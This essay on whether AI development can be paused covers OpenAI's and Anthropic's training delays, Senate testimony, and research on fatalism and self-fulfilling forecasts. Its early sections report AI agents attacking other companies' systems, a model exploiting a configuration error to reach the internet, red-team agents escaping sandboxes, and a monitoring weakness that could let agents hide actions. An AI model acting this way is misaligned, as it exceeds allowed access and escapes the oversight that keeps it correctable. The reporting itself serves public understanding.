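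When Trump met President Xi Jinping later in September, the governments did agree to the smaller step of sharing information about AI dangers, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Amodei's November essay also mentions a hotline for reporting incidents. Shortly after the meeting, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The Soviet Union and the United States also set up a hotline in 1963, and they kept adding to their arsenals for more than twenty years, though they signed several useful treaties during that time.

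### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. OpenAI said that its stricter security had caused "significant costs and delays". Its new monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

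The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI spent the pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, and some agents escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed training on October 1. It has said it expects to "hit pause" again.

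These pauses suggest that a company can sometimes stop despite competition. OpenAI had close rivals and stopped without waiting for a law or for Anthropic to do the same.

But these pauses don't clearly pass AI Impacts' test. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems exposes OpenAI to lawsuits, regulators and the loss of customers, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to repair its systems before continuing. The pauses resemble an airline grounding its planes after a crash more than a country renouncing a weapon. They show that a company will accept a short delay when its own safety procedures have visibly failed. It is less clear whether it would accept a long delay to protect other people from a danger that has not yet appeared.

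Outsiders could check only some of the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the fixes.

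### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

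Lifland (2026) gives a much smaller estimate of the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay, though they think the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The main reason is that Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods and testing them on smaller models, and the large run can use whatever they have found when it starts in January. Lifland's figure and Amodei's word "substantial" can both be right, because a six-week delay may lose a company a good part of its lead over a rival while hardly changing the date when somebody first builds a dangerous system.

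Another of Anthropic's promises may do more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule in force throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A short wait can have more effect than a long delay because it recurs with every new model and affects the process that accelerates AI progress.

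Amodei wants a law requiring such waiting periods, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's estimates for that are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to an AI model. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also come from people who want a much longer slowdown, although one could argue that their model would have helped their campaign more if it had made Anthropic's delay look more effective. Even a 90-day rule would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

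Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough to start. Its products came out as usual, with new models in September and on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Careful investors already knew about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed in its October filing to sell shares that it had put off a pretraining run for more than a month to protect its models from theft. That reason is partly selfish, since Anthropic would be harmed if its models were stolen.

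The blog's author believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The complaint is stronger against the 14-day rule, because Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as capabilities research. The same training technique can easily serve both.

Embedded evaluators are the obvious remedy, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff, reviewed its internal data, and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. Outsiders can therefore check at least part of what happens inside a frontier company.

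Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Tech Trenches points out that funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution. It does suggest that they didn't see the delay as a serious setback.

### A pause that nobody at the top has tried

So far the events of 2026 fit the view of Barnett and colleagues, who always allowed for delays. They don't properly test the stronger claim, that nobody *can* forgo the technology, because the people in charge haven't tried to forgo it. In his November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, on thezvi, wants him to separate the two objections by saying whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei would refuse even then, his opposition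 doesn't depend on whether a pause is possible.

Lifland would test whether AI can be held back. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown such as Plan A. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

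A smaller test is due sooner, in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. An extension would hurt the company more than the first six weeks did, especially if OpenAI and Google released stronger models in the meantime.

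## What believing in inevitability or impossibility does to decisions

Amodei calls a pause infeasible. If the other people who could bring one about agree and so don't try, their belief helps make it infeasible. But this assumes that people stop trying to change an outcome they think is certain, and many don't.

### What the senators heard

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* is a thematic analysis of six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony, and more of them came from the technology industry than from anywhere else. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. Senators took up these beliefs.

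William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", an image Senator Cory Booker had used at an earlier hearing. Dally argued that the algorithms are public and anyone can send software anywhere. He was right that nobody can recall a published algorithm, but that doesn't apply to future models, which will need the kind of chips Nvidia sells. Sam Altman described two options for OpenAI, both of which involved building the technology. It could give people time to adjust to it, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once.

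Leach's main example of a politician drawing the fatalist inference is Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. Leach takes him to have concluded that laws to slow AI or meaningfully shape it won't happen either. But Blumenthal's forecast was only about a pause, and his complaint about missing law enforcers sounds more like an argument for regulation. He hadn't given up on regulation, since less than two months later he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence from an independent body to develop advanced models.

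Leach quotes representative passages and doesn't count how often each belief came up, so the study can't show how far the witnesses changed anyone's mind. It does show a tension in the industry's case, because witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules might stall it. They could reply that AI is unstoppable worldwide and only the American lead is fragile, but then Congress can still affect who builds AI and when.

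### Does the public give up?

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest by an advocacy group, cites a March Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% agreed with both (66 + 76 − 100). Those people expect to have to live with advancing AI and still want it slowed, so they haven't concluded that nothing should be done because AI will advance anyway.

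Distrust of whoever would have to slow AI may matter more. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that Americans who trusted the government more were also more likely to support slowing AI or banning some kinds of it. This is only a correlation, but people might plausibly lose interest in a rule if they didn't trust anyone to enforce it.

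No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether telling people that AI is inevitable makes them less willing to act. The nearest is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and others read nothing. Of those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that figure by 2.6 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7.

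Yet people who read the optimistic or balanced statement became about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, even though the balanced statement made people want more intervention. This is possibly because the politician in each statement promised to act, which could make a signature seem unnecessary. In the whole survey, about 43% said they would sign a petition and about 3% did, so opinions about AI seem to be a poor guide to what people will do about it.

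Telling people that AI is close doesn't seem to change much either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Menon and Zhang told some people that human-level AI might be a few years away and others that it was much further off. The participants' policy preferences hardly changed.

FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to distinguish AI from human thinking because this "reduces fatalism". The evidence for that comes mostly from interviews and focus groups. In the institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), participants who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious, and began to talk about it as something people control. The institute also surveyed 7,867 Americans. Some of the questions listed in its *Methods Supplement* (2026)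 come close to measuring fatalism by asking whether the government, companies or society as a whole can reduce bias in AI. But these questions don't ask whether anyone can slow or stop AI's development. The reassurance is also questionable, because a system wouldn't have to be conscious to take over.

### Certain and nearly certain

Some older experiments compared certainty with near-certainty, though not about AI. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons had 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that a law lowering the limits would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more than students who read nothing about a law, while those who thought it was only probable liked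 them less. Both effects came mainly from students who drove often.

In the second experiment, 258 Americans answered questions about using a phone while driving. They cared less about being able to do it when a ban was certain, and more when there was even a "quite small" chance that officials would reject the ban. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

If people respond to AI in the same way, calling superintelligence certain would soften opposition, while calling it 95% likely would harden it. A company that wanted less opposition would then have a reason to round its forecast up to certainty. But these were small experiments about traffic rules. They measured attitudes minutes after people had read a few sentences, and nobody had to decide whether to campaign.

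The psychologist Kristin Laurin later ran three field studies of real changes, published in 2018 as *Inaugurating Rationalization*. The sample sizes come from Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

- **San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles.** Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban and 50 in the week after it. The second group viewed it more favourably.
- **Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios.** All the smokers in this study had already estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places. Laurin asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. Only those she asked afterwards lowered their estimates, as if to persuade themselves that the ban hardly affected them.
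- **Donald Trump's first inauguration.** Laurin surveyed 621 Americans twice before the inauguration and once in the three days after it. Nearly twice as many became more positive about Trump as became more negative. According to Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate.

In all three cases people already knew what was coming, but they became more accepting when it arrived. This suggests that companies may win more acceptance by putting AI into use than by predicting it. Laurin infers that polls taken before a change overestimate how much opposition there will be afterwards.

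People can feel a little better about an outcome and keep opposing it. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, millions of Americans joined the Women's March, one of the largest protests in the country's history.

### Fatalism about the climate

Psychologists have studied fatalism about climate change for longer than fatalism about AI. Mayer and Smith (2019) found, in survey data from many countries, that people who thought climate change was unstoppable tended to be less willing to change their behaviour or pay to limit it. We would expect this if people conclude that acting is pointless because the outcome is inevitable, but their unwillingness to act may also lead to the belief. For example, someone who doesn't want to give up flying has a motive to think that giving it up wouldn't help.

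Research on the Covid-19 pandemic gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* found that people's behaviour in the pandemic was correlated with whether they thought the world could change, but it found no effect of the belief on behaviour. It suggests that people who had ignored the guidelines might justify themselves by adopting the belief that the world can't change. An engineer who says that somebody else would build superintelligence anyway may likewise have adopted that argument after taking the job.

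Bad news doesn't always discourage people. Hornsey and Fielding (2016) gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about carbon emissions. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk than the pessimistic one did, and it motivated them less to cut emissions. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The gloomiest message increased people's sharing of climate information on social media the most, but it also made them do less of a tedious task that earned money for planting trees. Neither experiment included a message that climate change was unstoppable, which might discourage people more than a gloomy message does.

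### How a belief can help to make itself true

Even if few people draw the fatalist inference, a belief in inevitability can still affect investment, careers and regulation. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation because they don't want to put their own firms at a disadvantage. Other kinds of AI then lose money and staff. None of these people has to think that action is pointless, and an investor who expects AGI may work hard on it and so help to bring it about.

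The belief can also affect decisions by changing what people expect of each other. Suppose that 100 legislators are about to vote on a law to slow AI, which needs 51 votes. Thirty will vote for it and 20 against it whatever they expect the result to be. The other 50 would like it to pass but won't risk angering donors unless they expect it to succeed. The law will therefore get 80 votes if they expect it to pass and 30 if they expect it to fail, so either forecast comes true without anyone's wishes changing. Low trust can sustain a race between two countries in the same way if they are in an assurance game, where each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. It therefore matters who makes a forecast. When a committee chairman says that a pause won't happen, colleagues who might have supported one have a reason not to bother.

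Usually a belief would only shift the odds. Suppose the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2040 is 40% plus half of whatever probability people give it. The chance is then 90% if everyone thinks it is certain, and 50% if everyone puts it at 20%. Only a forecast of 80% matches the chance it produces. People who call superintelligence certain therefore make it more likely, but they are still wrong to be certain. If their belief brings it about, it wasn't inevitable, because it would have been less likely had they believed something else.

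Widespread belief that a technology is inevitable doesn't always make it so. In the 1960s many airlines and governments thought supersonic travel was the future of long-distance flight. That belief attracted a great deal of money, but the aircraft were still expensive and noisy. Congress stopped paying for the American airliner in 1971, and Britain and France built only 20 Concordes. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* gives a more recent example. Smartphones had come to seem a fact of life for teenagers until evidence of harm accumulated and American school districts began to ban them. The bans limited where children could use phones but didn't get rid of the phones.

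Forecasts may also be more persuasive when an AI makes them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people, which tested whether people would give up a guaranteed reward because an AI had predicted their choice, in a setup much like Newcomb's problem. The prediction influenced people, and the effect was similar whether the predictor was a virtual agent, a chatbot or simply labelled "AI".

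### Who gains from saying it?

O'Sullivan thinks that talk of inevitability benefits the people who build AI. If people believe that superintelligence is inevitable and dangerous, its makers look like indispensable guardians who need huge investments and little regulation. When they say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean "you can't stop us". To him, the fundamental question is who benefits from making people believe that AGI is coming, not whether it is.

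He is right that AI companies benefit, but a claim can be useful to the person who makes it and still be true. Umbrella sellers profit from forecasts of rain, and sometimes it rains. What the seller's interest changes is how much the forecast is worth as evidence. In terms of probability,

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × P(they say it if true) / P(they say it if false)

If a company is equally likely to call superintelligence inevitable whether or not it is, the company's claim doesn't change the odds, and one should ignore it and look at other evidence. The company's interest in making the claim would count against it only if the company were more likely to make the claim when it was false.

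Some people who expect superintelligence gain nothing by saying so. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares before he warned about it. Anyone deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence has to ask whether it is coming, not just who profits. O'Sullivan also has an argument that doesn't depend on motives. Researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century. That is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but a weaker reason to expect another long delay, because the systems of 2026 can do far more than the ones earlier forecasters knew.

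O'Sullivan also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, for example to warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment.

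This is good evidence that a few headlines don't distract the public. But O'Sullivan's complaint is mostly about governments and research funders, which have limited staff and money. A minister who sets up a team to study extinction may have to take people off something else, even if voters can worry about both.

### "Moonshine"

On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". His reasoning was sound for the methods of the day. When physicists fired particles at atoms, nearly all the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

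Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. As he later told the story, he was waiting to cross a street when he saw a way to avoid aiming at each atom separately. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, those two could hit two more atoms and release four. After 80 such steps there would be 2^80 (about 1.2 × 10^24) neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

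Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this, and chemists in Berlin didn't discover that uranium could be split until the end of 1938. But he thought the idea was dangerous enough that he patented it and tried to keep the patent secret. The War Office saw no reason for secrecy, but the Admiralty agreed to it in 1936. In December 1942 Szilard was in Chicago when Enrico Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction.

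Rutherford had shown that known methods could not produce atomic power, but he spoke as if no method could. He may have been less sure in private. Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, recalled Rutherford telling him to keep an eye on the subject. That would have been sensible even for someone who thought success very unlikely, because it took almost no money or effort.

Sceptics have often been right, too. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one since. Part of its reason was that the search had ruined people who spent their savings on it. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. The state set aside $5 million for research, but most physicists doubted the result, and other laboratories could not reliably reproduce it.

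Scepticism about AI has a mixed record. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was right to doubt it, but he also belittled the chess programs of the time, and in 1967 he lost to one.

The Academy had better grounds for its confidence than Rutherford did. Physicists later found a general law, the conservation of energy, that rules out every perpetual motion machine, including designs nobody has thought of. Rutherford had no such law against atomic power. A sceptic about superintelligence who points to the failings of today's models is in Rutherford's position. The sceptic may well be right for some years, but can't rule out that someone will find another way, as Szilard did.

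Szilard came to regret the consequences of his own belief. In 1939 he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he helped write the letter from Albert Einstein that alerted President Roosevelt to the danger. Many scientists joined the American project because they thought they were in a race. Late in 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but the others continued.
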